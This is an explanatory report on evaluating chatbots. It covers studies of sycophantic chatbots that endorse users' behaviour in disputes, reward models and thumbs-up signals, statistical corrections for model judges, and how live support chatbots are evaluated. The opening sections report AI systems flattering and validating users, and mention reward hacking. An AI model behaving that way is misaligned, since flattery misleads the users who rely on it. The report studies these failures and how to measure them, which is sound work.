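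A further test shows that a reward model need not share this bias. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, kept the 360 most likely to produce them, and collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then picked the reply that a reward model scored highest from larger and larger groups. If the reward model tended to score disempowering replies higher, larger groups should have led to more of them being picked, but the share hardly changed. Anthropic had trained this reward model for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have partly offset any tendency to reward replies that users approve of. However, using its scores didn't reduce the share of disempowering replies either, and the model that labelled the replies was inconsistent enough to hide a small effect.

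### Experiments with chatbots that agree or disagree

Only an experiment can show how similar users react to different kinds of reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. They first tested 11 chatbots on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had said yes. On average, the chatbots endorsed the person's behaviour in 51% of cases. The models included GPT-4o and others of its time, and Anthropic says its own models have become less sycophantic over successive generations.

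In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and half got one that disapproved. Afterwards they answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Question | Difference with the agreeing chatbot | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| How far were you in the right? | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
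| How willing are you to repair things? | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| How good were the replies? | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| How capable and reliable is the chatbot? | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| How likely are you to use it again? | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

The difference in rated quality is modest. If we picked one random user of each chatbot, the user of the agreeing chatbot would give the higher rating about 59% of the time, by a rough calculation that counts ties as half. An A/B test with thousands of users would easily detect this difference, and a developer who followed the ratings would release the agreeing version.

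Nobody knows who was right in these real conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason to feel more confident. The other two experiments avoid that problem by having 1,605 people imagine themselves in a dispute where the Reddit community had judged the person in their position to be wrong, then read a single reply. Replies that agreed with them raised their sense of being right by even more, about 2.0 points in one experiment and 1.5 in the other, and they again rated the agreeing replies as better. Neither the reply's tone, warm or machine-like, nor whether they believed a person had written it significantly affected their judgments of the dispute. Users also often described the agreeing chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

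Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeing ones. Cheng and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but writing to someone is closer to real behaviour than rating one's own willingness. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be one reason for the difference.

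The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic rather than agreement making them stubborn. Cheng and colleagues had looked at neutral replies, but found that people often took them as agreement. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects to the conclusion that sycophancy is harmful, because harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Someone without a chatbot might have asked a friend who always takes their side. This is a fair objection to claims about whether chatbots make people worse off overall, but it matters less to a developer choosing between two versions, because the developer is comparing them with each other.

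Hall and Hart (2026) added the comparison that Cheng's experiments lacked. In their study, which Lee describes, 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. People who talked with the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. The default model had about the same effects as the validating one.

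So a company would pick the validating chatbot if it asked users "Did you enjoy this?" and the challenging one if it asked "Did you learn anything?", although both questions rely on the user's opinion straight after the chat. Asking whether users learned anything may be an easy way to partly improve on the thumbs-up button, at least for conversations about personal problems, but people can feel they have learned something when they haven't. People may also write more when they are defending themselves. The study covered a single conversation on one kind of problem, and it didn't check whether anyone made a better decision.

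Developers can make chatbots less validating. Lee also reports that De La Rosa and Madisetti at Georgia Tech ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. An instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut replies that affirmed the delusions by 73.8%, and having the model also check its own answer increased the reduction to 77%. No real people took part, so the experiment doesn't show that the instruction would protect anyone. Hall and Hart's result also gives companies a commercial reason to hesitate, if customers are less keen to return to a chatbot that challenges them.

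### Where approval is good evidence

Developers should still consider what users like. Even after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Staff can read conversations with a thumbs-down to find bugs, ignored instructions and needless refusals, without training the model to earn more thumbs-up. The reading is necessary because people also press thumbs-down when a chatbot rightly refuses or tells them something unwelcome.

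How much a thumbs-up is worth depends on what the user can know when pressing it:

| Request | What would show that the reply helped | When the user can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort after a bad day | The person feels better | At once |
| A spreadsheet formula | It gives the right results | Within minutes, if they test it |
| A toast for a retiring colleague | The colleague and guests enjoy it | At the party |
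| First steps after losing a job | The person claims the benefits they are owed | After weeks |
| Whether to leave a partner | The person's life goes better than it would have | Perhaps never |

When a user wants comfort, their approval is close to being the goal, and when they want a toast written, their taste is at least a sensible guide. For requests further down the table, a thumbs-up increasingly reflects how convincing the reply was. Meta's experiment with heart reactions fits this pattern, because hearts rose most in casual and emotional conversations while predicted helpfulness fell.

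People don't always check a chatbot's answers, even when they can. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues (2026), people kept relying on a chatbot even though they could search the web. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and hardly on the answer itself. A warm style made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study with a similar result, in which people put more trust in chatbots that were more conversational, even when the chatbots gave misinformation. So training a chatbot on user approval of its factual answers may make it friendlier and its mistakes harder to notice.

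A serious objection to overriding users' preferences is that developers will sometimes misjudge what is good for people they have never met. Someone who wants sympathy after a breakup isn't necessarily wrong to want it, and a chatbot that lists their faults instead could be cruel as well as annoying. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as a good outcome, which it often is. But someone whose partner is abusive may be right to refuse, and a chatbot that kept asking them to consider the partner's feelings could harm them.

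*Who's in Charge?* has the same difficulty. It defines disempowerment by each person's own values, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues warn that a chatbot also disempowers people if it replaces their values with its own, even when the aim is to help. They accept that people may have a lasting wish to defer to a chatbot and don't regard deference as bad in itself. They also think that in an acute crisis, getting someone to safety should come before encouraging independence.

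A chatbot can often help by giving users more to base a decision on while leaving the decision to them. It can help with the message to the sister and mention how she might read it. It can comfort the person who has lost their job and tell them to claim unemployment benefit that day. Cheng's experiments compared only endorsement and disapproval, so they don't show how people would rate replies like these. If users like them nearly as much as flattery, much of the apparent conflict between pleasing people and helping them comes from bad replies, and developers could avoid it.

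### Asking later, measuring outcomes and counting return visits

OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o episode with *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. One way to measure long-term satisfaction is to ask people again after a week or a month, which suits advice that people act on. In a South Korean government survey that Lee cites, 449 of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those 449, 17.8% (about 80 people) said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. A company could ask people like these whether they would make the same decision again.

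The direct evidence for delayed ratings is limited. The regretful messages in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that some people change their minds after acting, but most people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept them, and would probably still have said they were satisfied if asked later. Later ratings also depend on luck, because the sister may stay angry even after a good apology. They also vary by chance, as people's repeated choices did after only three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A team should compare delayed ratings across two versions of a chatbot, and should not treat every changed rating as regret. It should also record who answers, since people who had a bad experience may have stopped using the chatbot.

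Measuring outcomes avoids relying on people's opinion of the chatbot. For the person who lost their job, a company could ask whether they filed a claim in the first week. Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025 that measured outcomes of personal conversations, one by Luettgau and colleagues and one by Kirk and colleagues. Neither found a lasting benefit to people's well-being. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed the chatbot's advice, which a company could have mistaken for success. The trials don't show that the advice was bad, since well-being is hard to change and an average can hide people who gained a lot. They do show that researchers can test whether advice helps separately from whether people follow it.

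A developer that releases a new model every few weeks can't wait months for the result of each trial, but it could run trials like these occasionally to find out which quick signals predict good outcomes. The choice of outcome can also be as disputable as any rubric. A filed benefit claim is easy to defend as a good outcome, but a repaired relationship is sometimes harder to defend, and a company that trained its chatbot to maximise reconciliations would risk a new kind of reward hacking.

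Retention, the share of users who come back, is much easier to measure, and people can't fake it as easily as a polite thumbs-up. Low retention is a good sign that a chatbot bores or frustrates people. On Chai, for example, retention data revealed a weakness in the reward model that lengthened conversations the most.

A sycophantic chatbot, though, is likely to retain more users. In Cheng's live experiment, people who had talked with the agreeing chatbot were about 13% more inclined to use it again, and Hall and Hart found the same preference for the validating one. But both studies measured intentions after one conversation, and people might in time tire of flattery or come to value being challenged. Until someone follows real users for longer, a company shouldn't count high retention as evidence that its chatbot isn't sycophantic. People also stop using a chatbot for good reasons, such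 as having made up with the sister they were asking it about.

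## How many human labels are needed once automated scores are added?

Detailed human labels like those in ABC-Eval cost about $5 a conversation, so labelling 10,000 conversations would cost around $50,000, and labelling 200 would cost $1,000. If a team picks the 200 at random, the share that people rate as good is an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the share they would rate as good among all 10,000. If people rate 74% of the 200 as good, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way.

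A model judge could grade all 10,000 for about $20 at Han and Kim's prices, with a margin of error below one point. But the judge may be much too lenient, and grading more conversations doesn't correct that. Several statistical methods combine a few human labels with many judge scores. The best can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is good, but almost none if it isn't.

### Correcting the judge's average

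Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. People label a random sample of conversations, known as the calibration set, and the judge grades the same sample. The average difference between the two shows how far off the judge is. The team then adds that difference to the judge's average for all the conversations:

estimate = mean judge score on all items + mean of (human label − judge score) on labelled items

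In symbols, if f is the judge's score, y is the human label, N is the number of conversations and n is the number that people labelled:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

The first sum runs over all N conversations, and the second over the n labelled ones.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 conversations. On 200 labelled ones, the verdicts are:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
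| **Judge passes** | 142 | 22 | 164 |
| **Judge fails** | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| **Total** | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The judge passes 82% of this sample and people pass 74%, so the judge's pass rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from its 80% pass rate on all 10,000 gives an estimate of 72%.

Its precision depends on how much the differences vary. The judge alone passes 11% of the labelled conversations and people alone pass 3%, so the difference is 1 or −1 in 14% of cases and zero in the rest. The variance of the differences is 0.14 − 0.08² = 0.1336, and the standard error of the estimate is:

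√(0.1336/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/10,000) ≈ 0.026

The standard error is 2.6 points with the judge scores, compared with √(0.74 × 0.26/200), or 3.1 points, for the human labels alone. A team would need about 280 human labels to get the same precision without the judge, so in this example 10,000 judge scores save about 80 human labels. Having the judge grade another 90,000 conversations would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 differences between human labels and judge scores.

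### Correcting the judge's error rates

An older method, the misclassification correction, comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of good conversations that the judge passes, here 142 of 148, or 0.96. Specificity is the share of bad ones that it fails, here 30 of 52, or 0.58. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge should pass 0.96θ of all conversations correctly and 0.42(1 − θ) by mistake. Setting the total to 0.80 and solving for θ gives:

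θ = (0.80 + 0.58 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.58 − 1) = 0.38 / 0.54 ≈ 0.70

So the same data give 72% with PPI and 70% with the misclassification correction. An appendix by Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, makes the difference easy to see by writing both estimates in one form:

human pass rate in the sample + weight × (judge's pass rate on all items − judge's pass rate in the sample)

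With these numbers, the estimate is 74% plus the weight times −2 points. PPI has a weight of 1. The misclassification correction has a weight of 1 / (0.96 + 0.58 − 1), or about 1.9, because the judge passes so many bad conversations. If 100 good conversations turned bad, the judge would pass only 54 fewer, so a drop of 2 points in its pass rate implies a drop of nearly 4 points in quality.

This reasoning is sound, but the judge's pass rate in a random sample of 200 could easily be 2 points too high by chance, and the larger weight magnifies that error too. The 70% estimate has a standard error of a little over 4 points, so the team would have done better to ignore the judge.

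A refinement called PPI++ chooses the weight that gives the smallest standard error. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 72.6% with a standard error of 2.5 points. The 200 human labels then give the same precision as about 315 would alone. If the judge is useless, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

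### Which correction is more precise?

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ordering holds in general for large samples and pass/fail labels. PPI++ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions, plain PPI is usually less precise, and the misclassification correction is the least precise. In simulations with 2,000 items, about 20, 100 or 200 human labels, and judges with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 to 0.8, PPI++ typically gave intervals 35–55% narrower than plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the misclassification correction had a weight of 5, and its intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

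They then tried real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people had compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same battles, 414 to 494 for each pair of models, and the researchers treated a random 10% of the human votes as the calibration set. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width, in percentage points |
|---|---|
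| PPI++ | 27–30 |
| Plain PPI | 35–44 |
| Misclassification correction | 76–96 |

An interval 96 points wide rules out almost no possible win rates. The uncorrected judge was worse in a different way, because in several cases its narrow intervals never contained the true win rate.

PPI++ clearly does best in this comparison, but the results don't show that the judges were worth using. The ordinary formula would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone. With judges this weak and so few votes, the team would apparently have done no worse using the votes alone.

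The misclassification correction is still useful because a developer may want to know how often the judge misses a bad conversation. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the two error rates to test whether a chatbot's failure rate is below a set limit. Suppose a company will release the chatbot in the example only if it can show that people would fail fewer than 35% of its conversations. The judge fails 58% of bad conversations and 4% of good ones, so it would fail about 23% of the conversations from a chatbot exactly at the limit. The judge actually fails 20% of this chatbot's conversations, so the chatbot appears to meet the limit.

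But the company estimated the 58% from only 52 bad conversations. To allow for this uncertainty and keep the risk of approving a chatbot whose true failure rate is at the limit to 5%, the method requires the judge to fail fewer than about 18.5% of conversations. The chatbot therefore doesn't pass, even though the 200 human labels alone, with 26% failing, would have been enough to approve it. If the company had known the judge's error rates exactly, the requirement would have been about 22% and the chatbot would have passed. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap". They found that their test beats human labels alone only when the judge is good enough, and they accept that PPI is often more powerful.

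### How many reviews a target needs

In planning a study, the most useful number is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. It is 0 if the scores don't help to predict the labels and 1 if they predict them perfectly, and in the example it is about 0.38. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels a combined sample is worth:

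effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of conversations and ρ² is the squared correlation. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts with the precision a team wants and calculates how many human labels it needs. Suppose a team wants the precision of 200 human labels and has a judge with a squared correlation of 0.7. If the judge grades 2,000 conversations, people need to label only 65 of them. If it grades 400, people need to label about 92.

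The number of human labels needed can't fall below the target times (1 − ρ²), however many items the judge grades. For Kim's judge that minimum is 60, so 2,000 judge scores already achieve most of the possible reduction in human labels. With a squared correlation (ρ²) of 0.1 and a target of 100 labels, doubling the judge scores from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels needed from 95 to 92.

For the chatbot in the example, estimating the pass rate to within 3 points would take about 820 human labels alone, or about 530 with the judge's 10,000 scores. Comparing two versions of a chatbot takes more labels because both estimates are uncertain. With 200 labels and 10,000 judge scores for each version, plain PPI gives a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference, so a team is unlikely to detect a 2-point improvement.

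A team can save a few more labels by asking people to review more of the conversations that the judge finds hard to grade. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, an easy one with a squared correlation of 0.8 and a hard one with 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 human labels takes as few as 94 labels, with 33 from the easy group and 61 from the hard one. A team that labelled 150 easy items and 45 hard ones would need about twice as many labels for the same precision. Compared with labelling the same share of each group, though, the best split saved at most 12.9% in the cases Kim tried, and only about 2% when the judge was moderately good at both.

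Unequal sampling is more useful when failures such as dangerous advice are so rare that a random sample of 200 will probably contain none. The team could instead label every conversation the judge flags, plus one in 50 of the rest. The estimate remains unbiased if each labelled conversation from the rest counts 50 times, because it stands for 49 others that nobody read. But then a single failure that the judge missed counts as 50 if it appears in that sample, so this approach is much better at finding dangerous advice than at measuring how common it is.

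### Thirty labels or fewer

Many teams have far fewer than 200 labels, and the usual guarantees for PPI assume large samples. Arawjo built a free software package, evalstats, for this situation. It chooses a statistical method based on the type of data and the sample size. It also estimates the PPI++ weight more cautiously, since a weight calculated from a handful of labels can be badly wrong. The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels for each chatbot or condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. In simulations with biased and noisy judges, the corrected tests kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

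A team could follow this advice and still gain very little. At a squared correlation of 0.4 (a kappa of roughly 0.6 for pass/fail labels), the judge makes each human label worth about 1.5 labels used alone. Arawjo considers the judge not worth using below 0.2 (a kappa of roughly 0.43). The judge in the example, with a kappa of 0.60, is about as weak as Arawjo would recommend.

The correction is still needed when agreement is high, and in some cases it is needed more. On 1-to-5 ratings, tests that treated the judge's scores as human ones gave the most false positives when a weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent. A judge with little random error can still slightly overrate one version of a chatbot relative to another, and with less noise in the scores, that small bias is more likely to look like a significant difference.

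One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics. Six model judges, whose scores Arawjo averaged, rated essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and those on another 0.06 too low, on a five-point scale. Their agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.66. A standard test on the judges' scores showed a difference between topics that would arise by chance only about twice in 10,000 times. After a correction based on 30 human labels per topic, the difference disappeared.

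Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random choices of essays to label. The correction led to a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as using only the human labels. The judges made each set of 30 human labels as informative as about 47, a much smaller gain than a researcher might expect from 860 automated scores.

Small samples can also make a judge look perfect. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time will match every human label in about a fifth of 30-label samples. PPI then estimates the judge's error as zero, with no uncertainty, so the reported margin is too narrow. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements per condition, one in each direction, and saying so in the report.

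### Why a weak judge saves so few labels

How often a judge agrees with people can be a misleading measure. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge 39,716 battles from LMArena, excluding ties, and it matched the human vote 68.34% of the time. They wanted to estimate the win rate of one model, GPT-4-1106-Preview. GPT-5.2 matched the human vote in 72.05% of that model's 5,360 battles. Because the model had won about 76% of them, picking it every time would have matched the human vote more often than GPT-5.2 did.

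A judge that always picked GPT-4-1106-Preview would have matched people 76% of the time, but it would save no labels because its verdict never changes. To save labels, a judge has to distinguish the battles GPT-4-1106-Preview won from those it lost. On those battles, the correlation between GPT-5.2's verdicts and human votes was only 0.1822. The square of that correlation is 0.03, so adding GPT-5.2's verdicts could make 100 human votes as informative as about 103.

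Xu and Sun tried to get more information from the same verdicts by using only some of them. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the prompt and the two replies, whether GPT-5.2 and the human voter would agree. Their method, filtered prediction-powered inference, uses GPT-5.2's verdict only where the classifier expects agreement. They apply the same filter to the labelled and unlabelled battles, so any bias it introduces cancels out. If a judge is informative about recipes but useless about poetry, the method can use its verdicts on recipes without adding noise from its verdicts on poetry.

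They tested this with 100 to 500 human votes and 1,000 or 2,000 unlabelled battles, repeating each combination 1,000 times. PPI++ improved only slightly on using the human votes alone, while the filtered version had clearly smaller errors in every combination. The result is promising but covers one model and one judge. The classifier also needs human votes for training, which a team starting without any would have to include in its label count.

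The evidence from workplace tasks is more discouraging. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 versions of model judges with ratings by people with experience in the relevant jobs. The workers found 61.1% of 4,501 replies acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. A correction can remove even an average error that large. However, no judge's scores accounted for more than 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, which limits the reduction in the standard error to about 4.3%. When Lyu and Thompson tried prediction-powered methods, the estimates were typically no more precise than those from the human labels alone.

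*The RAT* (2026), which tested systems that look up documents to answer questions, found a larger benefit. Adding 5,000 judge labels to 200 human-labelled samples narrowed the interval from 9.4 points to 8.0. About 275 human labels alone would have given the same interval, so each additional human label narrowed it as much as 66 judge labels. The judge often passed bad answers, so its approval was less informative.

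The table uses the formula above to show how many human labels each judge would leave a team needing to match the precision of 200, if the judge also graded 10,000 conversations:

| Judge | Squared correlation | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in Xu and Sun | 0.03 | 194 |
| Best judge in Lyu and Thompson | 0.085 | 183 |
| The invented example | 0.38 | 126 |
| Kim's example | 0.70 | 61 |

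The weakest judges come from real data and the strongest from an example, so most teams will probably save less than Kim's figures suggest. According to Lyu and Thompson, Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. This is a problem for developers of the strongest models, who have no stronger judge to use.

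Disagreement between people also limits how many labels automated scores can save. Lyu and Thompson had only one rating for each reply, and no judge can predict the part of a rating that depends on which worker gave it. If two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.36, about the level of agreement among HealthBench's physicians, even a judge that predicted the average person's rating exactly would have a squared correlation of only 0.36 with one person's rating. A team using that judge would still need nearly two-thirds of the labels it would need without one.

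### What breaks the corrections

All these methods assume that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the labelled conversations as on the rest. Labelling whichever conversations are convenient can easily violate this assumption. Suppose half the conversations in the example are long, and the judge is 16 points too lenient on those but accurate on the short ones. A random sample would show the average error of 8 points. A team that labelled only short conversations, because they are quicker to read, would find no error and report a pass rate of 80% instead of 72%. Labelling more short conversations would narrow the team's already small margin of error without correcting the 8-point error.

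A team can make a similar mistake by using the calibration set to improve the judge. If the team reads the disagreements, rewrites the judge's instructions and then measures the error on the same conversations, the judge will look more accurate than it is on new ones. Arawjo recommends setting aside separate conversations for improving the judge before looking at any of them.

A new version of the chatbot usually requires new labels, even with the misclassification correction, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity can change with the model being judged. Fiedler tested this on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. When Fiedler applied the error rates measured on Qwen's answers to both models, the estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a margin of error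 that ruled out a tie. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, and its interval didn't include the true difference either.

Changes to a chatbot could easily have this effect, as happened when the Center for AI Safety's judge graded newer models. If the new version writes longer replies and the judge overrates long replies, the old correction will be too small. A company that releases a version every few weeks should budget for a new calibration set each time, or at least for enough labels to check whether the judge's errors have changed.

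A change in the judge is cheaper to deal with, if someone notices it. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a model's answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts in the examples shown to the judge. Examples that were mostly "yes" raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. After such a change, the old correction is no longer valid, but the human labels still are, so the team can run the new judge on the same labelled conversations and calculate a new correction without paying for new labels.

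The human labels can also depend on which expert gives them. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled 320 chatbot replies to users who disagreed with the chatbot, and a second expert labelled 100 of the same replies. The two experts had a kappa of 0.54 on whether the chatbot had kept to its claim, about the same as the 0.52 between the first expert and the automated judge. A correction based on the first expert's labels estimates how that expert would label every reply. If the second expert is stricter, using their labels instead would change the estimate, and the margin of error doesn't account for this.

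Random inconsistency does less harm, because it widens the margin of error without shifting the estimate. A team with money for 200 labels should generally label 200 conversations once each and divide them among several raters, rather than have one person do them all. It should also record when each label was made, since people's standards can change.

### When the labels measure the wrong thing

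No correction can fix a wrong definition of quality. PPI estimates how often people would pass a conversation if they labelled all of them under the same instructions, and the 72% in the invented example estimates only that rate. If the rubric for job-loss advice leaves out unemployment benefit, the raters and the judge will both pass a comforting reply that never mentions it, so there is no difference to correct. Paying $50,000 to label all 10,000 conversations would make the estimate more precise, but the raters would still be using an incomplete rubric.

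Even a sensible definition involves choices that can't be settled with statistics. Lyu and Thompson's workers used a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a reply was just good enough to use without edits and 9 meant that it was superior. Counting scores of 7 or more as acceptable gives the figure of 61.1%. A company that promises excellent work should count only the higher scores, and would get a lower figure from the same ratings.

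Checking the definition does not have to cost much. In the example, cutting the calibration set from 200 labels to 180 raises the standard error only from 2.6 points to just under 2.8. The team could use the savings to pay someone who knows the benefits system to read a few of the conversations that both the raters and the judge passed.

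## Which signal should decide what a live chat service does?

A live chat service should use more than one signal to decide what it does, because each signal arrives at a different time and misses different things. A code check can stop a wrong refund before the customer hears about it. An A/B test can show that customers prefer a new version, but only after some of them have used it.

### A week at a furniture shop

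Suppose an online furniture shop has a chatbot that handles 10,000 conversations a week about deliveries, returns and refunds. The team wants to replace it with a version that has a warmer tone.

A customer asks for a refund on a broken lamp. Before the reply goes out, code checks that the order belongs to this customer and that the refund doesn't exceed the price of the lamp. If either check fails, the chatbot tries again or hands the customer to a member of staff. A model judge would keep the customer waiting and would sometimes be wrong about something a program can look up.

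That night, a model judge grades the day's conversations on criteria that code can't check, such as whether the chatbot dealt with the customer's actual problem. It also gives a confidence level for each grade.

On Wednesday, staff read 350 conversations from the past week. They draw 200 at random. The other 150 are ones where the judge was unsure, two judges disagreed, or the customer complained about a reply the judge had passed.

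On Thursday the team gives the new version to 5% of customers. In a week, that version handles about 500 conversations, enough to detect a serious problem but not a small improvement. If roughly 60% of customers get their problem solved without staff, the margin of error on the difference between versions is more than 4 percentage points. Splitting the traffic evenly for a week would reduce the margin to about 2 points.

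### Why the random sample stays separate

Suppose staff find faults in 20 of the 200 random conversations and 60 of the 150 hand-picked ones. The chatbot's failure rate is about 10%, and only the random sample shows this. Pooling the two samples would give 80 out of 350, or 23%. If staff reviewed 300 hand-picked conversations the following week and found faults at the same rates, the pooled figure would rise to 28% without any change in the chatbot.

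A conversation that the team draws at random must stay in the random sample even if the judge also flagged it, because removing it would make the chatbot look better than it is. Shuffling the random and flagged conversations together before staff read them also helps, since people look harder for faults in a conversation they know was flagged.

The hand-picked conversations are still better for finding things to fix. But they contain few cases where the judge was confident and wrong, unless the customer complained. The random sample is the main protection against these errors, and the corrections in the previous section also depend on it.

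### Which conversations need a person

*End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) tested a way to identify doubtful verdicts. A model wrote 300 questions and reference answers from 50 Vietnamese news articles, and a chatbot answered the questions. A judge then compared each answer with the reference in several steps, rating its confidence from 0 to 1 at each step. Multiplying these ratings gives an overall confidence, and any verdict whose confidence is below a threshold goes to a person.

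One question asked what coins a treasure contained. The reference answer gave the number of silver coins, their dates and the kings on them, while the chatbot said only that there were silver coins. The judge's confidence was 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 at successive steps, or about 0.1 overall, so the case went to a person. The human annotators disagreed about it too.

With a threshold of 0.4 and up to five steps, GPT-4o-mini flagged over 90% of its own mistakes, and people had to review less than 30% of the cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged only about 60% of its mistakes, and people had to review around 45% of the cases. A team therefore has to test the threshold on its own judge. The number of steps also matters because the confidences are multiplied, so five steps at 0.9 each give only 0.59.

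The questions were factual and had reference answers. Dang and colleagues expect a judge of more open-ended tasks to flag a large share of cases, leaving people with most of the work.

How useful human raters are also depends on the criterion. For a customer-service agent in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), automated and human ratings agreed 76–92% of the time on objective criteria but only about 60% on qualities such as empathy and frustration. On narrow factual criteria, an automated judge can do better than ordinary annotators. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared the judge and the annotators with an expert's labels on 522 summaries of support cases, using yes/no questions such as whether the summary covered the customer's issue. The judge did better on almost every measure. The furniture shop should probably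 have its staff spend more time checking tone than delivery dates.

### Results from a bank's chatbots

The most detailed results from a live service come from Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five chatbots tested with much the same routine as the furniture shop's. For a typical criterion, three analysts label a few hundred conversations, and the team tunes a model judge to match their majority verdict. The team then uses the judge's scores to rule out weak versions of the chatbot, and tries promising ones on 1–5% of customers before widening the test.

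Nubank tracks two main results. One is a recommendation score, based on asking customers straight after a conversation how likely they are to recommend the service. The other is the share of problems solved without staff. A/B tests gave these changes, in percentage points:

| Chatbot | Recommendation score | Solved without staff | Gap to human staff's recommendation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
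| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

The gap between the chatbots and human staff is hard to interpret because staff get the conversations that the chatbots give up on. Gupta and colleagues warn that a company can usually raise a chatbot's satisfaction score by passing difficult or frustrated customers to people. A company could also raise the share of conversations solved without staff by making staff hard to reach. A rise in only one of these numbers can therefore be misleading, and the card-delivery result is convincing partly because both rose so much.

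Versions of the card-delivery chatbot that failed the judges' criteria less often tended to get higher recommendation scores. The two best versions cut the failure rate by about 20–25 points and raised the recommendation score by 37. This is encouraging evidence for model judges because the recommendation scores came from real customers. However, much of the gain probably came from the chatbot's new abilities, since the original version could only look up articles or transfer the customer, while later ones could track deliveries and reissue cards. The judges' scores had also ruled out some versions before customers could use them, so there was no customer feedback to show whether the judges were wrong about those.

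The judges were only moderately accurate: on four criteria, they matched the analysts on 73–89% of test conversations. That accuracy seems to be enough for choosing which version to try next, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether one customer got good service.

### Predicting what the user will do next

A/B tests are slow, so developers would like to test new replies on old conversations. But the logged reactions are to the old replies. If a customer wrote "That's not what I asked" and the team then improves the answer, nobody knows how the customer would have responded to the new one.

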